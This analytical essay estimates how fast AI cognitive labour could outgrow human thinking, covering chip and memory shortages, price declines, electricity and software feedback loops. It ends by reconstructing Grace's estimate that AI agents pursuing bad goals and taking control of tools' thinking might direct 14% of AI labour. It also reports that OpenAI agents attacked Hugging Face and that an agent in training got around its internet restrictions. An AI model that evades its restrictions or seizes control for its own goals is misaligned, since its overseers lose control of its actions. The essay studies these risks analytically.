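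Part of that fall came from chips that do more arithmetic per dollar and from competition, which cut profit margins. To isolate the effect of more efficient models, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open models, which tend to sell for close to what they cost to run because anyone can host them. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining fall, which they attribute to better algorithms, was about threefold a year.

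The threefold figure covers algorithmic progress in a broad sense, including better training data and distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. It should therefore include much of the efficiency gain from larger training runs. If the one-for-one rule held, effective training compute growing more than tenfold a year would have made models about ten times as efficient to run. A threefold gain is closer to a square-root rule, under which a hundredfold increase in training makes a model of a given ability only ten times as efficient. The comparison is loose because the two figures come from different data, but it gives some reason to doubt that extra training yields a proportional increase in AI workers.

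The tenfold factor has another problem when it comes from prices. Token prices fall partly because chips improve, but better chips are also one reason why inference compute grows 2.5 times a year. Multiplying the two counts the same improvement twice. The growth in compute should be paired with the efficiency gain that remains after removing hardware and profit margins:

2.5 × 3 = 7.5 times a year

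If the supply of AI thinking grew 25-fold a year, after ten years it would be about 170,000 times as large as if it had grown 7.5-fold a year. Both rates are far faster than the human supply can grow.

MacAskill and Moorhouse could reply that a fixed score leaves out the main purpose of larger training runs, which is to produce models that can do things earlier models couldn't do at all. That is fair, but the best models also cost more to use. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks was rising by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and reasoned at greater length. A company with a fixed budget that always used the best model would therefore get better answers but fewer of them each year. If chip capacity grows by a factor of 2.5 a year while the compute the newest models need for each task triples, they can do fewer tasks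 at once.

The growth in the number of AI workers holds only at a fixed level of ability. At the frontier, growth comes mainly from workers getting better, and its size depends on how much a better worker is worth compared with several weaker ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a better worker is often worth far more, and they may be right, but they didn't try to estimate how much more.

### Growth in chips since the estimate

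The growth figure of 2.5 for inference compute now looks low. The ixbt.com article on AI chips reported that their total computing power had grown 4.6-fold in a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the combined memory bandwidth of all AI chips (the amount of data they can read from memory each second) has grown 4.1-fold a year and reached 70 million terabytes per second. Bandwidth is arguably the better guide, because a chip has to read so much data for each token.

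Both measures cover chips of every kind and use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Still, inference compute grows as fast as the total if companies use the same share of their chips for inference each year. Replacing 2.5 with 4.1 and keeping the threefold gain in efficiency gives growth of about 12 times a year, which happens to match the moderate scenario.

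Most of this growth comes from buying more chips. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its launch in 2016, after adjusting for inflation, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar has therefore grown about 37-fold, or about 50% a year. If spending on chips stopped growing, better hardware alone would still increase the supply of computing power at about that rate, but the supply would no longer quadruple each year.

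Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has also grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, slightly above the 4.5 that MacAskill and Moorhouse used, and that training costs have grown by a factor of 3.5 a year. This growth adds to the supply of thinking only to the extent that larger training runs produce better or cheaper models.

### How fast the price of performance is falling

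The efficiency factor is harder to update because recent studies disagree. Epoch's *The plunging price of thought* (Luke Emberson and David Roodman, September 2026) found that the cost of reaching a given level of performance had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. That is a factor of about 13 a year, a little more than the factor of ten that MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed.

*Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, an article on the Portuguese technology site Pplware, explains Emberson and Roodman's method. They used five benchmarks covering mathematics, science, chess and puzzle games. For each score, they found the cheapest model that could reach it at the time, counting both the number of tokens it used and the price per token. For example, in early 2025 one of OpenAI's o3 models could correctly answer about 81% of GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level multiple-choice science questions,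 at $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do so for $0.0004, about 725 times less. That fall was unusually steep. At a rate of 13-fold a year, the price would have fallen only about 47-fold in 18 months.

The price of a given level of AI performance falls fastest when that level is new. Just after a model first reaches a score, the price of achieving that score falls by 66% a quarter on average, or about 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls by 32% a quarter, or a little under 5-fold a year. Emberson and Roodman suggest, without testing the idea, that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until competitors catch up. The cost of producing AI performance may therefore be falling more slowly than its price, as Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* notes.

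Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the price per token fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Gundlach and colleagues give several reasons why their own figure, a factor of 5 to 10, is much lower. They counted the tokens each model used, which matters because a reasoning model can have a lower price per token and still cost more per answer. They had more models for each benchmark, and their data begin in 2024, after the very steep falls of the first years. They also found faster falls at higher levels of performance, ranging from a factor of 31 a year for the highest scores on GPQA Diamond to 1.7 for the lowest.

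Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower price decline using a different measure. He built a quality-adjusted price index, like those statistical agencies use for computers. To measure quality, he combined 4,605 benchmark scores into a single scale of ability, which he matched to more than 21,000 posted prices. From January 2025 to July 2026, the quality-adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. At that rate, the same money bought about 1.7 times as much each year as the year before, compared with 13 times in Epoch's study.

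Much of the difference comes from which models Epoch and Zhu count. Epoch follows a customer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough, while Zhu gives every model on sale equal weight, including those that hardly anyone uses. When Zhu weighted 56 models by the number of tokens customers used in 2025, the price fell about 21-fold in a year, compared with 7-fold without the weights. But the choice of models can't explain all of the difference, because when Zhu looked only at the cheapest models above a fixed level of ability, their price per token still fell by no more than 57% a year. His index also stopped falling in the first seven months of 2026, although the data for those months are consistent with a small fall or a small rise.

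Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, but could not tell whether it had risen or fallen. His main series fell, two others rose, and the uncertainty range for every series included the possibility of no change. He had counts of tokens per task only from the summer of 2026, and had to apply them to all earlier months. His series also covered just 14 of the 87 models that Epoch found to be the cheapest at some level of performance. His result therefore does not test Epoch's estimate, and is not evidence that the price per completed task has stopped falling.

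### What benchmark prices leave out

All these studies infer the price of thinking from tests, most of which consist of short, self-contained questions with known answers. A drop in the cost of answering multiple-choice chemistry questions may not bring an equal drop in the cost of running a chemistry project, where someone has to choose the question, notice when a result looks wrong, and coordinate with other people. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that benchmarks don't test long, complex series of tasks or knowledge that is hard to write down.

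Developers may also train models to do well on particular tests. In Zhu's data, six of the nine benchmarks he could check seemed to work differently for models released in different years, which could happen if newer models had seen the questions in training. Removing those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, but with one way of handling measurement error, it cut the estimated annual fall in price from 59% to 32%. Estimating the growth of AI labour requires knowing how much better one model is than another, which is much harder than knowing which is better.

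Customers don't always use the cheapest adequate model. A company that has built its software around one model has to test any replacement, so it gets the savings late or not at all. As models improve, people also give them harder work. In a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord about the cost of inference, Epoch AI notes that harder tasks often need more steps however good the model is. More of each year's extra capacity may then go into longer tasks, so a count of finished jobs could understate the growth in AI labour.

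In a study closer to real work, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated the longest task, measured in human working time, that AI can complete at least half the time for less than a set fraction of what a person would cost. AI is less likely to complete longer tasks, but those it does complete are more likely to be cheaper than human labour. The maximum length doubled at about the same speed whether the cost limit was strict or generous. This suggests that AI has become able to do longer tasks without their cost rising as a share of the human wage, although it doesn't show how well the results carry over to jobs unlike the ones in the test.

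None of these measurements shows conclusively how fast AI labour is growing. Benchmark prices support an efficiency gain of at least several-fold a year for someone who keeps switching to the best offer. Perhaps a factor of three of that gain comes from better algorithms. Nobody has measured the rate well for finished work of the kind people are paid to do.

### How long catching up would take

Uncertainty about the growth rate matters less than it might seem to whether AI thinking will overtake human thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine starting with the equivalent of 100,000 expert researchers, or 1% of the ten million people who work in research. Starting at 1% is also plausible for desk work, since the task-based conversion put worldwide AI use in early 2026 at the equivalent of 0.6% to 6% of the world's knowledge workers.

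If AI supply multiplies by *g* each year while human supply grows by 4%, the ratio between them multiplies by *g* ÷ 1.04. To reach parity from one hundredth, it has to grow a hundredfold, which takes:

years = ln 100 ÷ ln (*g* ÷ 1.04)

| Yearly growth in AI supply | Years to reach parity |
|---|---|
| 25 times | 1.4 |
| 12 times | 1.9 |
| 7.5 times | 2.3 |
| 5 times | 2.9 |
| 2 times | 7 |
| 24% | 26 |
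| 10% | 82 |
| 4% or less | never |

If the supply of AI thinking grows by a factor of 5 a year instead of 25, parity with human thinking comes only a year and a half later. Correcting the estimate for double-counted hardware makes a large difference over a decade but delays parity by less than a year. Even at Zhu's slow rate, with AI thinking per dollar improving by a factor of 1.7 a year and spending on it never increasing, AI would reach parity in just under ten years.

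The starting point also matters little at high growth rates. If AI now does only one ten-thousandth as much useful research as people do, all the times in the table double. With fivefold annual growth, that means about six years instead of three, but with 24% annual growth it means 52 instead of 26. Even growing from 100,000 workers to 8 billion, the whole human population, would take about three and a half years with 25-fold annual growth and seven with fivefold.

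These calculations assume a constant rate and apply only to work that AI can do. MacAskill and Moorhouse's own timelines are more cautious than the table's. They think AI will probably match human research effort within two decades, and possibly well within one.

They write that even if AI progress became 100 times slower, total research effort would still grow far faster than before. AI research effort would then grow by 24% a year, which is a hundredth of 2,400% but still six times the growth rate of human researchers. But while AI does only a hundredth as much research as people do, this raises total growth only from 4% to about 4.2%. The change becomes noticeable only after a couple of decades, once AI does a substantial share of the work.

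The claim also depends on measuring growth in percentages. The logarithmic rate is a stricter measure. If it fell by a factor of 100, AI supply would grow by 3.3% a year, more slowly than the number of human researchers, and would never catch up. The two would grow equally fast if the rate fell by a factor of 82. AI would still overtake human research in about 16 years if the rate fell by a factor of ten, and in about 38 years if it fell by a factor of twenty.

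Grace's forecast says "eventually" and gives no date, so it could still come true after a large slowdown. The supply of AI thinking only has to keep growing faster than the human supply for long enough, and a sustained difference of a few percentage points in growth rate would be enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that for things to carry on as usual, current trends would have to "effectively grind to a halt".

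The forecast would fail if AI supply stopped growing early enough. Starting from one hundredth of human research effort, it would have to grow a little more than a hundredfold to overtake the human total. If it grew 5 times a year for two years and then stopped, it would reach about 23% of the human total, and that share would then shrink as the number of researchers kept rising. If it grew 25 times a year for the same two years, it would reach nearly six times the human total.

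## What could stop AI thinking from outgrowing human thinking

By the task-based count, AI did roughly a hundredth as much desk work as people did in early 2026. A slowdown would only delay AI catching up, so Grace's forecast fails only if something keeps AI below the human total permanently. The main things that could do this are a shortage of chips, power or money; abilities that AI never acquires; a lack of customers; and a deliberate decision to stop.

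### Chips and the money to buy them

An AI chip has three components that are hard to make. The logic die does the arithmetic, stacks of high-bandwidth memory feed it data, and advanced packaging joins the two on a thin layer of silicon wiring. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced logic chips and also does the packaging. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the memory.

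According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging limited AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, when Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together bought nearly all that TSMC could supply. TSMC responded by adding capacity. Estimates that Epoch AI uses put TSMC's packaging capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. By then memory had become the scarcer component, and Epoch AI expects it to stay scarce through 2027.

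Memory makers think the shortage could last longer. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that SK Hynix has already committed more than half of its 2027 and 2028 production to long-term customers. Micron's chief executive expects supply to be much tighter in those two years than in 2026, according to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*. AI data centres will take roughly 70% of this year's DRAM, the type of computer memory that includes high-bandwidth memory. Even if they took all of it, leaving none for phones and laptops, they would have only about 1.4 times as much. Most further growth in their memory supply therefore has to come from new factories.

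Logic may be the next limit. The four chip designers used only about 12% of advanced logic production in 2025, so they could get more by outbidding phone makers. But AI chips are moving to TSMC's newer 3-nanometre process, where capacity is tight. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* argues that the large cloud companies would spend more if enough logic and memory were available. Packaging has not fully recovered either. I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* cites research firm TrendForce's forecast that the shortage will ease only slightly by 2027, although TSMC plans to expand capacity by more than 60%.

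These shortages slow the growth in the supply of AI thinking but haven't stopped it. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026, during the memory shortage, that the world's capacity to run models was more than tripling each year. SK Hynix plans to spend at least $30 billion on new capacity this year, up from about $23 billion in 2025, and some customers have reportedly offered to pay for its production lines.

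Investment could dry up more suddenly. The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* puts the capital spending of five large technology companies at more than $400 billion in 2025 and projects a 75% rise in 2026, which would bring it to about $700 billion. These companies can cut their plans if they stop expecting good returns. In October 2026, SK Hynix reported record revenue while its shares were trading at less than half their mid-year peak, because investors feared that AI spending would slow.

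A crash could shrink the supply of AI thinking for a time, since chips eventually fail and someone has to pay for replacements. But a crash would prove the forecast wrong only if investors permanently lost interest in a technology that already earns billions. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, found no single compelling reason for growth to stop before 2030. It lists changes in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible causes of a slowdown. Its forecasts end in 2030, when the computers for the largest training runs would cost about $200 billion, and growth at the present rate can't continue for many years after that.

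### Electricity

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so the power that all human brains use is:

8 billion × 20 watts = 160 gigawatts

According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives their average power:

485 terawatt-hours ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 55 gigawatts

Human brains therefore use about three times as much power as all the world's data centres, including the many that store files and serve web pages. The IEA expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 108 gigawatts and around 3% of the world's electricity. This implies that world electricity use will average about 3,600 gigawatts. If machines were as efficient as brains, they would need between 4% and 5% of that to do as much thinking as all of humanity.

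At today's efficiency, the answer depends on how one converts AI thinking into human terms. The table below uses Epoch's estimates of what all the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce. Those chips fill about 48,000 racks, and the table assumes each rack draws 150 kilowatts with cooling, or about 7 gigawatts in total. It counts an eight-hour day for each knowledge worker and 16 waking hours for everyone else. The last row instead counts one H100 running at full speed as one brain, using the chip's 700-watt rating and leaving out cooling.

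| Basis of the estimate | Power to match 1 billion knowledge workers | Power to match all 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| The brain's own efficiency | 20 GW | 160 GW |
| Thinking speed, short requests | 1 GW | 16 GW |
| Finished tasks, average coding sessions | 11 to 110 GW | 180 to 1,800 GW |
| Finished tasks, very long sessions | 130 to 1,300 GW | 2,100 to 21,000 GW |
| Arithmetic of the brain, H100 chips | 700 GW | 5,600 GW |

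Based on average coding sessions, supplying enough electricity for AI to match human desk work is feasible. The upper estimate is about what the IEA expects all data centres to use in 2030. On the same basis, matching all human thinking would take between 5% and 50% of the world's electricity. The highest figure in the table is about six times the world's electricity. If efficiency never improved, a lack of electricity could stop AI from passing the human total, at least if most of the work needed very long sessions.

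But efficiency is improving. *AI in 2030* projects that installed computing power will grow 2.3-fold a year while AI's electricity use grows 1.6-fold, so computing power per unit of electricity would grow about 1.4-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms add roughly another factor of three each year. If both trends held, the 21,000 gigawatts would fall to 160 in a little over three years. With better hardware alone, it would take about 13 years. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, though engineers may never get silicon chips to do the same thinking on that little power.

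AI could also catch up with human thinking even if the grid grew slowly. The IEA expects the electricity use of AI-focused data centres to triple by 2030, which means growth of about 25% a year. Combined with the gain in hardware efficiency, that would increase AI labour about 1.8-fold a year even if algorithms stopped improving. Starting from one hundredth of the human total, AI would reach parity in about eight years. If algorithms also kept improving threefold a year, it would take less than three years.

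### Abilities that AI might never learn

These calculations cover only the work that AI can do. If machines never learn some kinds of thinking, the ratio R stays at zero for those kinds, however many chips there are. AI could then do far more thinking than people in total while people still did all the thinking in, say, negotiation or scientific judgement. Grace's statement about the amount would be true, but it wouldn't show that AI had overtaken humans in every kind of thinking.

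*AI in 2030* explains why growth in computing power isn't enough to predict whether AI thinking will outgrow human thinking. Once AI starts to improve at a task as models get larger, further improvement is fairly predictable. But if it hasn't started to improve at a task, there is no trend to extrapolate, and existing tests may leave out the tasks that are hardest for machines. The weaknesses the paper listed in 2025 included illogical errors, unreliable reasoning, and difficulty using long documents to solve hard problems.

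It gave proving a substantial new mathematical theorem without help as an example of a task where larger models had not yet brought much progress, but that example dated quickly. In October 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, that it was publishing 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, many with proofs in a form that a computer can check. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors. This doesn't show that every gap will close, but it is a reason to be wary of assuming that AI will never do what it can't do this year.

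*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports how the Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered questions about general AI that April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AI counts as AGI only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. If AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050. The median for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, is 2047. Combining the experts' two medians (80% × 50%) gives very roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

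Grace's claim about quantity could still hold in the other 20%, because a system that beat the professionals in every desk job except one would fail the institute's definition of AGI but could supply most of the world's desk work. AGI's arrival wouldn't establish the claim either, because the definition leaves out cost, and AGI could exist for years while being too expensive to run in large numbers.

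Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, doubts that large language models, today's main method, can reach human-level intelligence. He calls them "not a viable path" to it, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026), and his own research is on alternatives. Someone who agrees with him can still accept Grace's forecast, which isn't tied to language models or any other method.

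This reply weakens the case that AI will catch up within a few years, because the growth rates behind that expectation mostly describe language models. If AI needs a different method to learn the missing abilities, those rates are weak evidence of when it will get them. The forecast that AI will "eventually" do more of every kind of thinking then rests on a more general expectation that researchers will find a way to make machines do what brains do. That expectation seems reasonable over a century, but it is much weaker support than a measured trend.

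### Whether anyone would pay for it

People might have no use for so much thinking. So far, lower prices have led them to use more of it and to spend more in total. The IEA reports that the energy needed for each AI task is falling faster than for anything else in the history of energy. Yet data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025, while world electricity demand rose by 3%. Epoch AI found that the number of tokens that Google and other providers process has been growing about tenfold a year, and *AI in 2030* puts the growth in AI companies' revenue at about threefold a year.

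Software engineers alone could use a large part of the present supply of tokens. Apple reportedly lets some of its software engineers spend up to $300 a day on them. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and in a 2025 survey 47% of developers said they used AI every day. Epoch calculated that if all these daily users used AI as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion written tokens a second. The Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could have produced about 6 billion a second in coding sessions of average length.

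These figures may exaggerate demand for AI. Agents reread the same material many times, and a company trying out a new tool may give its staff a budget that it later cuts. Growth from a small base also doesn't prove that use will grow another hundredfold.

Using AI to do the work of a billion people would have been very expensive at 2025 prices. Epoch estimated that GPT-5 cost $1 to $10 to do software work that would take a human an hour. At that price, the work of a billion people, each working 2,000 hours a year, would cost $2 trillion to $20 trillion a year, in a world economy of a little over $100 trillion. If the price fell tenfold, it would cost $200 billion to $2 trillion. The lower figure is well under what five technology companies are investing in 2026.

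AI thinking could still outgrow human thinking if prices keep falling, even if demand responds only weakly to price. Suppose a hundredfold fall in price leads people to use only ten times as much. They would then use a hundred times as much after a 10,000-fold fall. That fall would take about three and a half years at the rate Emberson and Roodman found, about 13-fold a year, and a little over eight years at threefold a year.

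In paid desk work, AI could come to do as much as humans without any increase in demand, because employers could give it half of the existing work. On the broader reading of Grace's claim, which covers all human thinking, replacing workers isn't enough, because people who lose their jobs don't stop thinking. AI would have to do as much thinking as all 8 billion people, which would double the total.

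Weak demand would keep AI from doing far more thinking than humans only if use levelled off before that point and stayed there. This could happen if people had to read everything AI produced, because their reading time is limited. But a company can have AI test software or compare a million possible drug molecules, and look only at the result. In lawsuits, elections and markets, how much thinking one side needs depends partly on how much its opponent has, so neither side has an obvious point at which to stop buying more.

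### A decision to stop

In 2026 AI companies halted some of their own work for safety reasons. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). In September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering training, testing and any use of tools by its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

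That month, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to control its speed. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry should pace itself. President Trump did not agree and vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press article *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*.

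None of these pauses limits the total amount of AI thinking. When a company stops training its newest model, customers can keep using older ones, and chip makers keep shipping chips to run them. A cap on the total would have to cover the use of AI as well as its training, and apply in every country with enough chips to run AI on a large scale. Governments would also have to keep it in place indefinitely, because a cap that lapsed after thirty years would only delay the growth.

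A cap on chips would be easier to enforce than most caps, because one company does most of the packaging and three make the memory. But it would not be enough. If the number and quality of chips stayed the same while better algorithms each year tripled the work those chips could do, AI would still go from doing a hundredth as much thinking as all humans to doing just as much in a little over four years.

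Governments would therefore have to restrict improvements in software too, and software is much harder to track than chips. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that most proposals for regulating AI rely on measuring computing power. Rapid software progress would quickly make those measures outdated. Regulators would have to follow AI companies' research and test the models those companies use internally.

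This is the clearest example of something that could make Grace's forecast wrong, but governments would have to agree on it and keep to it, and the forecast assumes they won't.

### AI that improves its own software

Software might also improve much faster. In a software feedback loop, AI systems do the research that improves AI software, and the better software provides more and better AI researchers. Eth and Davidson studied whether progress would speed up or fade without new hardware once AI could do all the research work of an AI company.

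Whether software progress speeds up or slows down depends on *r* (not the ratio R), the number of times software doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. Software has doubled when the improvement is as useful as having twice as many AI workers on the same chips. If *r* is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer, because improvements get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows.

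Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, turned this into a simulation. In their model the time for each doubling is:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(*p* × (1/*r* − 1))

Here *p* measures how much the pace of research rises when the number of AI researchers doubles. Their middle estimate is 0.3, which is low because research also needs computing power for experiments and adding researchers brings diminishing returns. Each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the one before if *r* is 1.2, their middle estimate. It takes 14% less if *r* is 3.6, the top of their range, and 37% more if *r* is 0.4, the bottom.

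Most of the early speed in their model therefore comes from the first step. They assume the company replaces each human researcher with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. Because the company has no additional chips for experiments, they expect software to improve only about 8 times as fast as before, with a range of 2 to 32.

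The estimate of *r* starts from data on image recognition and goes through a series of adjustments:

| Adjustment | Resulting estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Growth in training efficiency compared with growth in researchers | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models further after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
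| Researchers get no larger hardware to design new algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Improvements become harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

The final figure is close to the starting one only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel. Without the two upward adjustments, the same method gives an *r* of about 0.4, and the loop fades. Davidson and Houlden put the chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump at about 60%. Eth and Davidson gave a 30% to 60% chance of a loop that accelerates, which they call a software intelligence explosion. The two estimates aren't independent, because Davidson worked on both and both use much of the same data.

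The strongest reason to expect the loop to fade is that researchers learn what works by running experiments, which need computing power. In the simulation, more labour can always make up for a lack of computing power, although with diminishing returns. If that isn't true in practice, the fixed supply of chips limits the speed of progress, however many AI researchers there are. Eth and Davidson reply that better software lets each experiment use less computing power, and that researchers can learn a good deal from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Eth and Davidson still cut their estimate of *r* from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware.

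Training time is another possible limit, because a new AI model can take months to train. Developers could use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten the next training run. If the first run took two months and each later one took three-quarters as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into eight months. When Davidson and Houlden added this limit to their model, the results barely changed.

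Software can't improve forever, so the loop must eventually end. Davidson and Houlden estimate that efficiency could still increase by a factor of 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ after AI takes over the research. They assume that training the first such AI takes 10²⁸ FLOP. A person's learning up to the age of 30 takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, using Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing power. This suggests that AI training could become 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning, though Davidson and Houlden allow for anything from a hundred to a million times.

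The rest of the headroom comes from ways machines might learn better than people. A person sees far less data than a brain of that size could probably use, spends much of the day on unrelated things, and can share what they learn only through language. Davidson and Houlden estimate the combined gain from these and similar differences at a factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰, though they say these figures involve a fair amount of guesswork. The largest past gain in training efficiency they cite is a factor of about 100 over three years.

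With these inputs, the simulation gives about a 60% chance that software alone would produce more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, in one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten. Davidson and Houlden describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the exact numbers.

The loop could matter for Grace's claim even without accelerating. A hundredfold increase in AI research labour takes fewer than seven doublings. Davidson and Houlden assume that software now doubles every three months, so with their middle values and no new chips, seven doublings would take about ten weeks. With their lowest values for the initial speed-up, *r* and the headroom, and the middle value for *p*, seven doublings would take about three years. Both estimates assume an AI that can already do every part of the research.

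Sceptics think the loop would stop much sooner. Davidson and Houlden cite Erdil and Barnett (2025), who doubt that it would last for more than a tenfold improvement in algorithms. If ten times better algorithms meant ten times as many AI workers, AI would grow from 1% of the human total to 10%, and the rest of the growth would have to come from more chips.

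## Why a risk estimate can leave out the exact size

If nothing permanently stops AI thinking from growing, R (the ratio of AI cognitive labour to human cognitive labour) will pass 1 and keep rising. Grace assumed this and expected R to become very large, but she left it out of her estimate. She could do so because she was estimating shares, which barely change as R rises once AI does nearly all the thinking.

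### The comparison in symbols

Grace gave no formulas, so the algebra here is a reconstruction of her reasoning. Count all human cognitive labour as one unit, so that AI systems supply R units. Three shares then describe what the thinking is for:

- *b* is the share of AI labour that serves bad futures.
- *g* is the share of AI labour that serves good futures.
- *h* is the share of human labour that serves good futures.

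*b* and *g* don't have to add up to 1, because a lot of thinking has no obvious bearing on the long run. Assume for now that no human labour serves bad futures. The bad side then has *b*R units out of a total of 1 + R:

bad share of all labour = *b*R ÷ (1 + R)

Grace's figure for *b* was 14%. If AI does a hundredth as much thinking as people, the bad share of all labour is about 0.14%. If each does half the thinking, it is 7%. It reaches 12.7% when AI does 10 times as much thinking as people (R = 10) and 13.9% when AI does 100 times as much. Beyond that it barely rises, because it can't exceed 14%.

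This helps because nobody knows how large R will become. MacAskill and Moorhouse's two projections for the decade after parity differ by a factor of ten million, but if *b* is 14%, the bad share of all labour at the end of the decade is 14% in both, to several decimal places.

### When bad outweighs good

Grace wanted to know whether more labour would go towards bad futures than good ones at some point. The good side has *g*R units from AI and *h* from people, so the bad side is ahead when:

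*b*R > *g*R + *h*

If *b* is no larger than *g*, this never happens, however much AI labour there is. If *b* is larger, it happens once R passes a threshold:

R > *h* ÷ (*b* − *g*)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that half of human labour and 10% of AI labour serve good futures. With *b* at 14%, the threshold is 0.5 ÷ 0.04 = 12.5, so the bad side has more labour than the good side once AI does more than 12.5 times as much thinking as people. If 20% of AI labour serves good futures instead, the bad side always has less. The table gives the labour on each side, with all human thinking counted as 1.

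| R | Labour for bad futures | Labour for good futures if *g* = 10% | Labour for good futures if *g* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 12.5 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 3 |
| 100 | 14 | 10.5 | 20.5 |
| 1,000 | 140 | 100.5 | 200.5 |

In the last row, people contribute half a unit to totals in the hundreds, so which side leads depends almost entirely on how AI labour divides between the two. The amount of AI labour doesn't determine which side gets more of it. With a thousand times as much AI thinking as human thinking, the bad side leads by about 40 units if *g* is 10% and trails by about 60 if *g* is 20%.

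Some people work towards futures that others would call bad. If a tenth of human labour went towards such futures, people's net contribution to good futures would fall from 0.5 to 0.4, and the threshold in the first example would fall from 12.5 to 10. *b* would still have to exceed *g* as long as people did more for good futures than for bad ones.

Economists who study contests call a fixed advantage of this kind a headstart. They use formulas that turn each contestant's effort into a chance of winning. In the simplest of these, doubling everyone's effort changes nobody's chances. *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* (Yu, 2025) examines formulas in which contestants also have some chance of winning without any effort. In one example, three contestants make efforts of 2, 1 and 0, and each has a headstart of 1. The first contestant's chance of winning is 3/6, or 50%. If all three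 double their efforts, it rises to 5/9, or about 56%, because the headstarts now count for less. With further doublings it would approach two-thirds, the chance the first contestant would have without headstarts.

Human labour gives the good side a head start, but that head start matters less as R grows, so the exact size of R eventually stops mattering. This is true even if the side with more labour doesn't always win. If each side's chance of winning were proportional to its labour, the bad side's chance with *g* at 10% would be 19% at parity and 57% when R is 100, and would never exceed 58%. With *g* at 20%, it would level off at about 41%.

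### How Grace arrived at 14%

The 14% comes from four guesses. Grace guessed that agents would do 28% of AI thinking and tools the other 72%, that agents would control half of their own thinking, that they would also gain control of 20% of the tools' thinking, and that half of their goals would be bad.

1. Agents' own thinking under their control: 28% × 50% = 14%
2. Tools' thinking under agents' control: 72% × 20% = 14.4%
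3. Thinking that serves bad goals: (14% + 14.4%) × 50% = 14.2%

She told her audience that she had made these numbers up. About half of the result comes from agents taking over some of the tools' thinking. *b* would be 7% if they took over none of it and about 21% if they took over 40%. Doubling the share of thinking that agents do, from 28% to 56%, would raise *b* only to about 18%. So the result is more sensitive to how much of the tools' thinking agents take over, a guess she gave no argument for, than to how common agents will be, which she discussed at some length.

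Her guesses also leave people in control of about 72% of AI thinking, made up of the tools' remaining work and the half of the agents' effort that goes on tasks for their owners. Suppose people put the same fraction of this towards good futures as they do of their own thinking, and count none of the agents' own goals as good. Then *g* is 0.716 × *h*. When R is very large, the bad side leads only if:

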